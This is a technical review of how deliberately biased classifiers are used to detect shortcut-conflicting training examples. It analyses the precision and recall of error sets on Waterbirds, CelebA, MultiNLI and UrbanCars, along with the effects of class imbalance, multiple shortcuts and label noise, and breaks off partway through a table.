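Clark, Utama and their colleagues reweight the loss by 1 − p, where p is the biased model's probability for the correct label. This works well only if the biased model is very confident on aligned examples. Suppose 0.5% of examples conflict with the shortcut, each with p = 0.02, and examples are sampled in proportion to 1 − p. If the aligned examples have p = 0.9, only 5% of the sampled examples are conflicting. The share rises to 33% at p = 0.99 and 83% at p = 0.999. Han and colleagues therefore divide the model's scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

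The derivation holds only while the loss is higher on conflicting examples than on aligned ones. A new network, or one pretrained on ImageNet, has about the same loss on both groups, so Han and colleagues start the main model as a copy of the biased model. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, accuracy was 66.5% without this step and 97.5% with it. Both runs used generalised cross-entropy and random image changes such as rotation. Much of the method's success on that dataset therefore comes from the starting point, whatever the quality of the biased model.

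On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, the full method reached 76.8% accuracy on conflicting test images, compared with 55.9% for standard training and 70.6% for the best earlier method. On CelebA and CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was within half a percentage point of the best earlier methods.

### Is more bias always better?

A biased model is usually better for detection when it relies more on the shortcut. In the NICO++ experiments, average precision rose with the gap between the model's accuracy on aligned and on conflicting training images (correlation 0.85). The gap was 0.23 with strong weight decay and 0.001 with standard training.

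But methods that increase the bias can be applied too strongly. On NICO++, the variance of p was highest at λ = 1.0 and fell by more than half at λ = 2.0, where average precision was also lower. A network under such a strong penalty probably cannot learn even the shortcut well, so it starts to misclassify aligned images.

Removing the intended feature carries a similar risk. If a photograph shows a waterbird on an unclear background, a model given the whole image may still label it correctly. A model given only the background is more likely to get it wrong, and the photograph would then be falsely flagged as conflicting. Because aligned examples are common, even a small increase in the rate of these errors can outweigh the benefit of finding more conflicting examples.

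The most biased model is not always the best guide for training the main model. Kim and colleagues' committee becomes less biased as it learns from the main model, which raised worst-group accuracy from 81.3% to 85.5%. Its later weights are probably worse for detecting conflicting images, since they drop those that the main model already gets right. Once flags are good enough, improving them also has a limited effect on accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the projected model's flags with the true groups added only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

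## How many of the flagged examples really conflict with the shortcut?

Most evidence so far is indirect, because it comes from the accuracy of a main model trained with the flags. Liu and colleagues checked Just Train Twice's flags directly by comparing its error sets with the group labels on four datasets.

### The audit of Just Train Twice

The recall and precision in the table are for the group on which a standard model had the lowest test accuracy.

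| Dataset | Group with the lowest accuracy | Share of training set | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | Training set flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 5% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 9% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | about 30% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 | about 11% |

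Recall is high except on MultiNLI, but at least four in five flagged examples belong to other groups, some of which also conflict with the shortcut.

Enrichment, in the last column, is recall divided by the share of the training set that the biased model flags. On MultiNLI, the model misclassifies about 30% of training pairs, so a random list of the same length would contain about 30% of the neutral pairs with a negation, while the flagged list contains 67%.

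### Rebuilding the Waterbirds error set

The Waterbirds error set has about 257 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. The counts for the other groups can be calculated from their enrichment. For example, landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training set and 6.97 times as common in the error set, so they make up 26.5% of it, or 68 images.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the group flagged |
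|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

Of the 257 flagged images, 117 (46%) conflict with the shortcut. The training set has 240 conflicting images, so the biased model flags 49% of them and misses about half. Conflicting images are about nine times as common among the flagged images as in the training set.

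The 87.5% recall for waterbirds on land therefore overstates how well the biased model detects conflicting examples overall. It flags only 37% of landbirds on water, even though they conflict with the background just as much and the standard model's test accuracy on them is almost as low (73.3%, against 72.6% for waterbirds on land).

The biased model predicts against the background on about 3% of aligned images and 51% of conflicting ones, so it has already learned a good deal about birds. If it did so equally often on both, as the simple formula assumes, a precision of 46% would go with a recall of 94%.

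### Class imbalance as a source of flags

Almost all the false alarms are waterbirds on water, which a model relying on the background should classify correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images are waterbirds. When its prediction is uncertain, a model can lower its average loss by leaning towards "landbird".

Separating the flags by class supports this explanation. The biased model misclassifies 185 of the 1,113 waterbirds (17%), and only 49 of those are on land, a precision of 26%. It misclassifies just 72 of the 3,682 landbirds (2%), and 68 of those are on water, a precision of 94%. A mistake is therefore strong evidence of a conflict with the background only for landbirds.

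The imbalance is larger in CelebA, where 15% of the training images show blond people.

| CelebA group | Enrichment | Test accuracy of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 10.44 | 47.2% |
| Blond women | 5.42 | 89.1% |
| Non-blond men | 0.32 | 99.3% |
| Non-blond women | 0.01 | 95.1% |

The error set has roughly 14,000 images, and about three-quarters of them show blond women and so align with the shortcut. The biased model, trained for one epoch, misclassifies nearly half of all images of blond women.

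The two non-blond rows may be swapped in the paper, because a model that associates women with blond hair should make more mistakes on non-blond women than on non-blond men, as the standard model does in the last column. The paper's definition of minority groups includes non-blond women. By that definition, 45% of the training images conflict with the shortcut, but only 10% of the error set does, or about 24% if the rows were swapped by mistake, so a random sample would contain a larger share of conflicting images in either case.

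CivilComments is the most extreme case. For all eight identities, enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments and between 0.03 and 0.09 for non-toxic ones. Since the biased model flags about 11% of the data, it must misclassify around 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones. It therefore labels almost everything "non-toxic", and its error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments.

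The flags on CivilComments therefore carry almost no information beyond the class label. A harmless comment that mentions Muslims almost never gets a flag. Enrichment also doesn't match the standard model's accuracy. The model's test accuracy is 74.6% on both toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Black people, but their enrichments are 8.53 and 0.07, respectively. The overlap between the flags and the class label probably also explains why balancing the two classes, without any biased model, does about as well on this dataset as methods that look for groups.

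MultiNLI has three classes of similar size, so class imbalance should matter much less there.

| MultiNLI group | Enrichment | Test accuracy of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with negation | 2.2 | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 77.0% |
| Entailment, with negation | 1.14 | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 81.8% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, with negation | 0.19 | 94.5% |

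We would expect this order from a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. It rarely misclassifies contradictions that contain a negation, and most often misclassifies neutral pairs that do. But the signal is weak. Entailed pairs with a negation also conflict with the shortcut, but are only 14% more common in the error set than in the training set.

### Better flags can make a worse main model

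Since so many flags are wrong, we might expect removing the false alarms to improve Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by taking all the waterbirds on water out of the error set. In a second test, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. In a third, they used the group labels instead of the biased model to give extra weight to all the conflicting images and no others. The table gives precision and recall for conflicting images, calculated from the reconstruction above.

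| Images with extra weight | Precision | Recall | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error set | 46% | 49% | 86.7% |
| The error set, each image swapped for another from its group | 46% | 49% | 86% |
| The error set without waterbirds on water | 97% | 49% | 80.7% |
| All conflicting images and no others | 100% | 100% | 75.9% |

Removing the false alarms doubled the precision but lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Using perfect flags lowered it by almost 11 points. The drop was even larger on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 57.2% with perfect flags and 81.1% with the error set.

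The makeup of the upweighted training data may explain this. With 100 copies of every image in the error set, waterbirds rise from 23% to 64% of the training images. About 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are then on water, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data, so the background is a weak predictor of bird type. Without the extra copies of waterbirds on water, only 18% of waterbirds are on water, while the share for landbirds stays at 64%. Water backgrounds are then associated with landbirds, so the main model can learn the reverse shortcut.

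In Waterbirds, even with perfect flags, no amount of extra weight on the conflicting images changes the class imbalance, because waterbirds make up 23% of both the conflicting and the aligned images. In CelebA, 98% of the conflicting images, as Liu and colleagues define them, show non-blond women, so the extra weight goes mostly to the non-blond class, which is already too large.

The swap test lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the number of images from each group seems to matter much more than which images they are. The test doesn't show whether correct flags are better than incorrect ones, because each replacement comes from the same group as the image it replaces, so the precision stays the same.

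In another swap test from the same paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the flagged aligned images with random aligned images, without keeping the two types of bird in proportion. Worst-group accuracy fell considerably, but it fell only slightly when they replaced the flagged conflicting images with random conflicting ones. They mention the changed class balance as one possible reason for the larger drop. Of the 140 flagged aligned images, 136 are waterbirds, but a random 140 would include only about 32. For a related test, they also note that they kept the weight tuned for the original error set, so some of the losses might disappear with new settings.

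Zhu and colleagues tested how sensitive their method is to wrong flags by picking a percentage of the training images at random and giving each one a random group within its class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high when they did this to fewer than 10% of the images. On a dataset like Waterbirds, 10% would add around 230 false alarms, about as many as there are conflicting images.

The main model's accuracy is a weak test of whether individual flags are correct. A method can produce an accurate main model because its flags happen to fix the class balance, and a better detector can produce a less accurate one.

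*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared Just Train Twice and two other methods that infer groups, with many settings for each, and measured how accurately each run separated majority from minority examples in a validation set with group labels. On all three datasets used for this analysis, runs that separated the examples more accurately tended to produce main models with higher worst-group accuracy. The correlation was strong for two of the methods and slightly weaker for the third, which clusters a model's early outputs.

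Both findings can be true. The classes are the same size in all three datasets, so false alarms can't help by correcting a class imbalance. The comparison also includes settings that work very badly, while the swap test varies a list that already works well. A detector that finds almost no minority examples will probably produce a poor main model, even if the choice among decent lists matters little.

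Joshi and colleagues also doubt that all minority examples are equally useful when there are more classes. On their four-class datasets, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy. They argue that the extra weight has to go to examples that represent their class well, not to outliers. They didn't test this by swapping examples, but the 0.7-point result comes from a two-class dataset and may not carry over to datasets with more classes.

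### Newer measurements on Waterbirds

Zhu and colleagues measured precision and recall for waterbirds on land again, using image features from the smaller of their two main CLIP models. Just Train Twice had 78.6% recall and 24.1% precision. Their own method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, removes the class names' directions from the features before training the biased model, and had 80.4% recall and 44.3% precision. A simpler detector, which flags the images that CLIP misclassifies without any additional training, had 46.4% recall and 15.6% precision.

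The training accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for two restricted standard models are enough to estimate how many errors each made, though they did not build error sets themselves. A model that they stopped training early classified 86.2% of all training images correctly but only 7.1% of the waterbirds on land, so it made about 660 errors, 52 of them in that group. A model with a strong penalty on large parameters classified 97.6% of all training images and 35.7% of the waterbirds on land correctly, so it made about 115 errors, 36 of them in that group.

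The detector in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) does not use a weakened model. Kumar trains an ordinary network until it fits its training data, blurs every training image, and flags the images whose predicted label changes. The idea is that the network classifies aligned images by a general rule that survives blurring, but has memorised the conflicting ones in a more fragile way. The method does not require choosing when to stop training.

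The blur test flagged 462 Waterbirds images, about twice as many as conflict with the background. Of the 462, 169 do conflict, a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. The flagged set contains more of the conflicting images than the error set of Just Train Twice, but also more false alarms. The false alarms also differ between the two sets. About 256 of the blur test's 293 are landbirds on land, the largest group, and only about 37 are waterbirds on water.

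The next table collects these results, giving recall and precision only for waterbirds on land so that they are comparable. The first row is a rule that uses only the background.

| Detector | Images flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 240 | 100% | 23% |
| Standard training, stopped early (Sagawa and colleagues) | about 660 | 93% | 8% |
| Standard training, strong penalty (Sagawa and colleagues) | about 115 | 64% | 31% |
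| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | about 257 | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| Just Train Twice, CLIP features (Zhu and colleagues) | about 180 | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| CLIP without training (Zhu and colleagues) | about 170 | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate (Zhu and colleagues) | about 100 | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| Blur test (Kumar) | 462 | 70% | 8% |

Project-Probe-Aggregate has higher precision than the background rule, even though the background rule detects conflicts perfectly. Zhu and colleagues take the method's high precision and recall as a sign that its biased model relies more on the shortcut. But a model that relied completely on the background would only match the background rule.

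A precision of 44.3% is possible only if the biased model fails to flag many of the landbirds on water. It flags about 100 images, 45 of them waterbirds on land. Even if all the others were landbirds on water, the flags would cover only about 42% of the conflicting images. Project-Probe-Aggregate is clearly better than Just Train Twice at picking out the smallest group in this comparison, but we can't tell from these figures which method finds more conflicting images.

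The blur test has less evidence behind it than the other methods. Kumar reported results for one dataset and one random seed, did not vary the blur strength, and did not run earlier methods under the same conditions.

### When precision matters and when recall does

Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision when the flags are used for weighting. A false alarm gives an aligned image more weight than it needs, which does little harm, but a missed conflicting image keeps its low weight. Retraining with the flags gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 85.8% for training with the true groups.

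This is reasonable as long as precision isn't too low. If a method gives every flagged example the same extra weight, increasing that weight moves a group's share of the training data toward its share of the error set, which is its precision. With Just Train Twice, waterbirds on land can't rise above about 19% of the training data, however many copies it makes. On MultiNLI, the limit for neutral pairs with a negation is 2.2%. The six copies that Liu and colleagues chose raise these pairs' share only from 1.0% to about 1.7%, compared with 16% for waterbirds on land. This is a likely reason Just Train Twice closes less of the gap to Group DRO on MultiNLI than on the other datasets.

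Kumar's method partly avoids this limit by dividing each class into flagged and unflagged images and drawing equally often from all four sets. But false alarms still weaken the effect. Only about half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, so waterbirds on land make up about 13% of the draws, compared with 25% with true group labels.

Precision matters more than recall for someone who reads flagged examples to discover an unknown shortcut, because they need only enough examples to recognise the pattern. About nine of 20 random images from the Waterbirds error set would conflict with the background, compared with one of 20 random training images. That is probably enough to notice a pattern, although the reader might first notice that most of the images show waterbirds. Reading the classes separately would help, since nearly all the flagged landbirds are on water. On MultiNLI, about three of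 100 flagged pairs would combine a negation with a label other than contradiction, compared with about two of 100 random pairs. That difference is too small to reveal the shortcut to a reader.

Precision also matters when researchers use flagged examples as a hard test set. Suppose a model is right on 60% of conflicting examples and 97% of aligned ones. It would score 60% on a test set of only conflicting examples, but about 80% if 46% of the examples conflicted, as in the Waterbirds error set. That would halve its measured error rate. The actual score might be lower, because the aligned examples that a biased model gets wrong are probably harder than average. Missed examples can also distort the score if the detector misses some groups more than others. Waterbirds on land are 42% of the conflicting images in the Waterbirds error set, but only 23% of those in the training set.

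## When does a biased model miss a shortcut?

A biased model's mistakes can't be used to find a shortcut if the model has memorised the shortcut-conflicting examples, if the dataset contains none, or if the model never relied on the shortcut. A model may not rely on a shortcut if the shortcut is hard to learn or another one is easier.

### Memorising the conflicting examples

A network trained for too long may keep using the shortcut for most examples and memorize the few exceptions individually, for instance by a detail of a particular photograph. Its error set is then empty, although it still fails on new conflicting examples.

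In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained nine image networks in the standard way, most of them on only 800 images, and kept the version of each with the highest validation accuracy. Seven of the nine classified every training image correctly. On new images, the worst-group accuracy of those seven ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%, and was below 10% for three.

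Four of the datasets have 16 conflicting images among the 800 training images and four among the 200 validation images. The published accuracies are precise enough to work out how many errors of each kind the networks made:

| Task | Shortcut | Training errors | Validation errors | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square dark or bright? | background brightness | 0 | 5 (4 conflicting) | 1.8% |
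| Is the person smiling? | how solid a watermark is | about 82 (13 conflicting) | 12 (4 conflicting) | 7.3% |
| Is the person blond? | gender | 0 | 16 (2 conflicting) | 38.2% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | the hospital's stain colour | 0 | 2 (2 conflicting) | 9.2% |

Three of the four networks fit their training images without error, which leaves no training errors to flag. The fourth, the network for smiles, did not, and its training errors include 13 of the 16 conflicting images. All four networks make errors on validation images, 35 in total. Of these, 12 are on conflicting images, about 17 times what their 2% share of the validation data would predict. These counts are very small, and Delzer and Bender warn that two validation images per rare group are too few for choosing settings reliably.

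In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network memorizes training examples that conflict with the shortcut. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured how strongly the loss on each group depended on each channel, a set of weights that responds to one visual pattern. They then set the most influential channels to zero, at most three at a time. Training accuracy on the conflicting groups changed by up to 11.96 points, compared with at most 2.15 for the aligned groups. Test accuracy on the conflicting groups stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if these channels store particular training images rather than general knowledge about birds.

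However, this network had memorised only part of the conflicting data. It correctly classified 88 of the 184 landbirds on water and 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy on these two groups was about 12 and 13 points lower than its training accuracy, while the gap on the aligned groups was at most 1.4 points. Its training errors would form a set of 231 images, 113 of them conflicting, with nearly the same precision and recall as the Just Train Twice error set. But the researchers had picked the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

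You and colleagues did not try using the channels as a detector, which would mean flagging the training images whose predicted label changes when the channels are removed. Unequal group sizes are an obstacle to this. A shift of 11.96 points is 22 landbirds on water, while a shift of 2.15 points is about 23 waterbirds on water or 75 landbirds on land, so at least half of the flagged images could be false alarms. You and colleagues used a similar idea in training, making the network's internal features agree with those of a copy that lacks 0.01% of the neurons. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.87 points over standard training, which is indirect evidence that the memorised exceptions matter.

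### No conflicting examples in the data

If the shortcut holds for every training example, any mistakes the biased model makes are on aligned examples. In the formula for the precision of the flags, r is then 1 and the precision is zero, however closely the model follows the shortcut.

If every zero in a dataset is red and every red digit is a zero, the labels fit "red" as well as they fit "zero", and nothing in the images shows which one the task is about. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues showing that shortcuts cannot in general be identified without side information, because two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable.

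*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on datasets with no conflicting training images. The table gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Young or old faces | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.6% / 100.0% | 38.0% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 97.3% | 21.7% / 95.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 1.1% / 100.0% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 39.9% / 83.5% |
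| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 0.7% / 100.0% | 34.2% / 90.5% | 40.1% / 71.6% | 63.1% / 48.4% |
| BiasEdit | 91.3% / 96.6% | 62.5% / 98.9% | 59.0% / 96.9% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

On Colored MNIST, the two methods that use a biased model do not help. On Dogs & Cats and Waterbirds, they gain accuracy on conflicting images but lose it on aligned ones. With BiasEnsemble, Lee and colleagues' method for filtering the biased model's training data, accuracy on aligned waterbird images falls below 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. These methods probably give extra weight to aligned images that are hard for other reasons, such as an unclear background.

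These losses are easy to overlook because earlier papers often chose the best epoch by accuracy on conflicting test images and, for some datasets, reported only that number. With the epoch chosen this way, BiasEnsemble scores 74.9% on conflicting Dogs & Cats images, compared with 25.8% for standard training. But it scores 39.0% on aligned images, compared with 93.5% for standard training, so its average over the two groups is lower.

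BiasEdit does better because it doesn't look for errors. A pretrained image-tagging model lists keywords for each photograph. For each class, the method considers the keywords that make the class more likely, and picks the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the keyword applies reduces the uncertainty about the class:

mutual information = H(class) − H(class | keyword)

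Here H is the entropy. For Waterbirds, the method picked "water" and "forest", and for the faces it picked "woman" for young people and "man" for old ones. It then edits the images to break the link, for example by turning a young woman into a young man.

Suppose two classes have equal size, and a keyword applies to every image of one class and none of the other. The mutual information between keyword and class is then 1 bit. If the keyword is wrong for 5% of each class, it drops to 0.71 bits. A complete correlation is therefore the easiest case for this measure, although it leaves a biased model with no shortcut-conflicting examples to find.

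The side information comes from the tagging model and from the class names, which the method uses to discard the keyword for the class itself. The method can find a shortcut only if the tagging model has a word for it, and it could mistake a legitimate cue for a shortcut. If "webbed feet" were the most informative keyword for waterbirds, the method would treat it as a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that are hard to learn

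If the shortcut is a complicated pattern, a weakened model may not learn it, and its errors will then be a mix of hard examples.

In the experiments of Delzer and Bender, gender was the most complicated shortcut. A network has to combine beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup to recognise it, whereas background brightness is a single quantity. The network for blond hair relied on gender less than the other three networks relied on their shortcuts. It classified half of the conflicting validation images correctly, and only two of its 16 validation errors were on conflicting images, compared with four of five for the squares. Hair colour is also easy to learn, though, so comparing datasets doesn't show whether the network relied less on gender because the shortcut was difficult or because the task was easy.

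When a shortcut is harder to learn than the intended feature, it often does no harm if the biased model misses it, because a model trained the standard way doesn't rely on it much either (Nam and colleagues' benign case). The dangerous shortcuts are in between, too hard for the biased model to learn in one epoch but easy enough for the main model to learn later.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a shortcut of this kind in UrbanCars, a dataset they built for telling city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The researchers trained a standard network and measured how often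 its predictions matched each shortcut on a validation set where neither shortcut predicted the type of car. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in only 60.6%, where 50% would mean no relation. After two epochs, both figures were about 71% to 72%.

A biased model that stops after one epoch would therefore mostly miss the object, though the two shortcuts are equally reliable.

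### Several shortcuts at once

In UrbanCars, the background and object shortcuts fail independently. Both hold in 90.25% of the training images, only the background fails in 4.75%, only the object fails in 4.75%, and both fail in 0.25%. A biased model that always predicts the class that the background suggests would flag the 5% of images with the wrong background. Only one in 20 of these also has the wrong object, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, so the flags are no better than a random sample for finding images where the object shortcut fails.

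Giving the flagged images extra weight stops the background from predicting the label, but the object still matches the label in 95% of those images. The main model can then switch from relying on the background to relying on the object, as it switched between the two background colours in Multi-Color MNIST. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

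The last three columns of the table show how many points a model's accuracy falls below its average when one or both shortcuts fail. The average is weighted by the training proportions.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop when only the background fails | Drop when only the object fails | Drop when both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
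| Just Train Twice, biased model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Creager and colleagues' method (EIIL), 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| Creager and colleagues' method (EIIL), 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both shortcuts | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

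With a biased model trained for one epoch, both methods reduce reliance on the background and increase reliance on the object. With one trained for two epochs, they do the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the object later, but that can't be the whole explanation, because after two epochs the network's predictions matched the two shortcuts about equally often.

The size of the effect varies. For Just Train Twice with one epoch, the drop for the object grew by only 2.1 points, and the drop for images where both shortcuts fail shrank from 69.2 to 40.1 points. Every method in the table improves on standard training for those images, so a biased model that misses one shortcut can still help.

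More accurate flags for the background would not have prevented the switch, since Group DRO with true background labels has the largest drop for the object in the table. Group DRO reduces both drops only when it has labels for both shortcuts. Li and colleagues' own method needs no labels. It swaps backgrounds and objects between images and reduces all three drops to 5.9 points or less, but someone has to identify both shortcuts first.

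They ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, with texture, background and a watermark as the shortcuts. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters, and a standard ResNet-50 uses it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to test images raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. With Just Train Twice the increase was 32 points, and with Learning from Failure it was 36. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so these increases differ from the standard network's by one and three photographs. The other measures changed by about one point or less, so it is fairer to say that the biased models found nothing useful on ImageNet than that they made things worse.

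It is hard to predict how shortcuts will combine in a given model. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. It leaves the effects of such interactions to future work.

### Do large pretrained models still learn the shortcut first?

The errors a pretrained model makes early in training on a new task also depend on what it learned during pretraining.

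A pretrained model may rely on a shortcut before it is trained on a new task. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images used to train versions of CLIP. In their test, CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet, yet adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

Later training can also weaken a model's reliance on a shortcut. One test measures how much accuracy an image model loses when the background no longer matches the object. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 10.4 points when researchers trained only its last layer on ImageNet and 4.4 points when they trained all its layers. The same network without the extra pretraining lost 5.4 points.

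Neither result shows whether large models go through a phase in which they use only the shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) called for more research on how shortcuts arise when pretraining is followed by training on a smaller dataset. Even the much smaller network in the UrbanCars experiment did not rely only on the shortcut after one epoch. The background conflicts with the label in half of the validation images, and the network's predictions did not match the background in 17.4% of all validation images. If these mismatches were at least as common on conflicting images as on aligned ones, the network would have misclassified between 65% and 83% of the conflicting images.

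It is safer to check whether a new model relies on shortcuts early in training than to assume that it does. If researchers have a small set of examples with a known shortcut, they can save the model's predictions every few hundred steps and check whether, at any point, the predictions agree with the shortcut more often than with the label. This doesn't directly test for unknown shortcuts, but a model that never goes through such a phase for an easy, known shortcut is a poor candidate for early stopping.

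### Checks for each case

A biased model that has memorised its training data makes almost no errors on it, so the errors have to be collected on examples the model did not train on. Splitting the data into five parts and training five models, each without one part, gives a held-out prediction for every example. Methods that train twin networks on separate halves use the same idea. The held-out part has to be large enough to contain some shortcut-conflicting examples. For a 95% chance of at least one, it needs about 300 examples if 1% of the data conflict and about 3,000 if 0.1% do. Seeing a pattern among the conflicting examples takes several times more examples.

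Delzer and Bender also tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which works on a fully trained network without using its errors. It makes a heat map of the regions that influenced each prediction and groups similar heat maps, so that images classified by their watermark end up together. It gave usable group labels for five of their nine datasets, but for neither of the two where gender was the shortcut. Finding the groups sometimes took extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found them.

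A biased model can miss a shortcut when the dataset has no conflicting examples. Held-out examples from the same source don't help, because the shortcut holds for them too. Counting how often keywords, file properties or recording sites occur in each class can reveal a complete correlation. Collecting a few dozen examples from elsewhere can also help. For example, none of the validation photographs in ImageNet's carton class has the watermark, and the ResNet-50 scored 48% on them, compared with 76% on all classes.

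Another option is to change an image just enough to change the model's answer, then have a person look at what changed. If making a watermark more solid changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the model relies on the watermark. Delzer and Bender used such edited images to correct biased models, and note that the approach can work even when some groups have no examples.

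**Hard or multiple shortcuts.** A practical test for missed shortcuts is to train several biased models of different strength, for example by stopping after one, two and five epochs or by using networks of different sizes, and compare which examples they get wrong. Examples that every model gets wrong may conflict with the easiest shortcut, or may just be hard or mislabelled. Those that only a stronger model gets wrong are worth checking separately, because they may conflict with a second shortcut that the weaker models haven't learned. For example, a weaker model that had learned only the background would correctly classify a city car in an alley with a cow beside it, while a stronger model that had also learned to associate cows with country cars might not.

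The same comparison is useful after training the main model. If that model makes fewer errors on the held-out examples that the first biased model flagged but more on others, it has probably switched to another shortcut. In UrbanCars, someone who checked only the images with the wrong background would have missed that Creager and colleagues' one-epoch method more than doubled the drop in accuracy on images with the wrong object.

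## When does a biased model flag the wrong examples?

A biased model can flag an example as shortcut-conflicting when it is only mislabeled or difficult for some other reason. It can also mark an example as shortcut-aligned, and so as less useful for training, when the main model would have learned the task from it. These mistakes are separate from the false alarms that class imbalance causes.

### Wrong labels

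Suppose someone mislabels a photograph of a sparrow in a forest as "waterbird". A biased model that follows the background correctly predicts "landbird". But the prediction differs from the label, so the image enters the error set along with images of real waterbirds in forests.

Wrong labels can easily outnumber real conflicts among a biased model's errors. Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1% conflict with the shortcut and 5% have the wrong label, and the biased model always follows the shortcut. About 495 of the 500 wrong labels fall on aligned examples, and the model misclassifies all of those. The other five or so fall on conflicting examples, where the wrong label matches the shortcut, so the model's prediction counts as correct. The model misclassifies the remaining 95 conflicting examples. Only 95 of its 590 errors (16%) are therefore real conflicts. The enrichment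 is still about 16, so the error set can look good to someone who hasn't checked the labels.

In the precision formula, a wrong label has the same effect as a departure from the shortcut. If the model departs from the shortcut with probability e and a share η of the labels is wrong, the rate to use in place of e is

e + η − 2eη

In Garg and colleagues' Waterbirds example, e is 0.02 and about 72% of the flags are correct. If 5% of the labels were wrong, e would rise to 0.068 and the share of correct flags would fall to about 42%.

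Label errors on this scale are realistic. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, cite estimates that up to 40% of the labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong. Some benchmarks also include errors on purpose. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 25% of the labels in a two-class version of Colored MNIST are wrong.

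### What wrong labels do to the main model

Oh and colleagues added random wrong labels to Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Their own method, entropy-based debiasing, is the last one in each half.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
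| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, entropy-based debiasing | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
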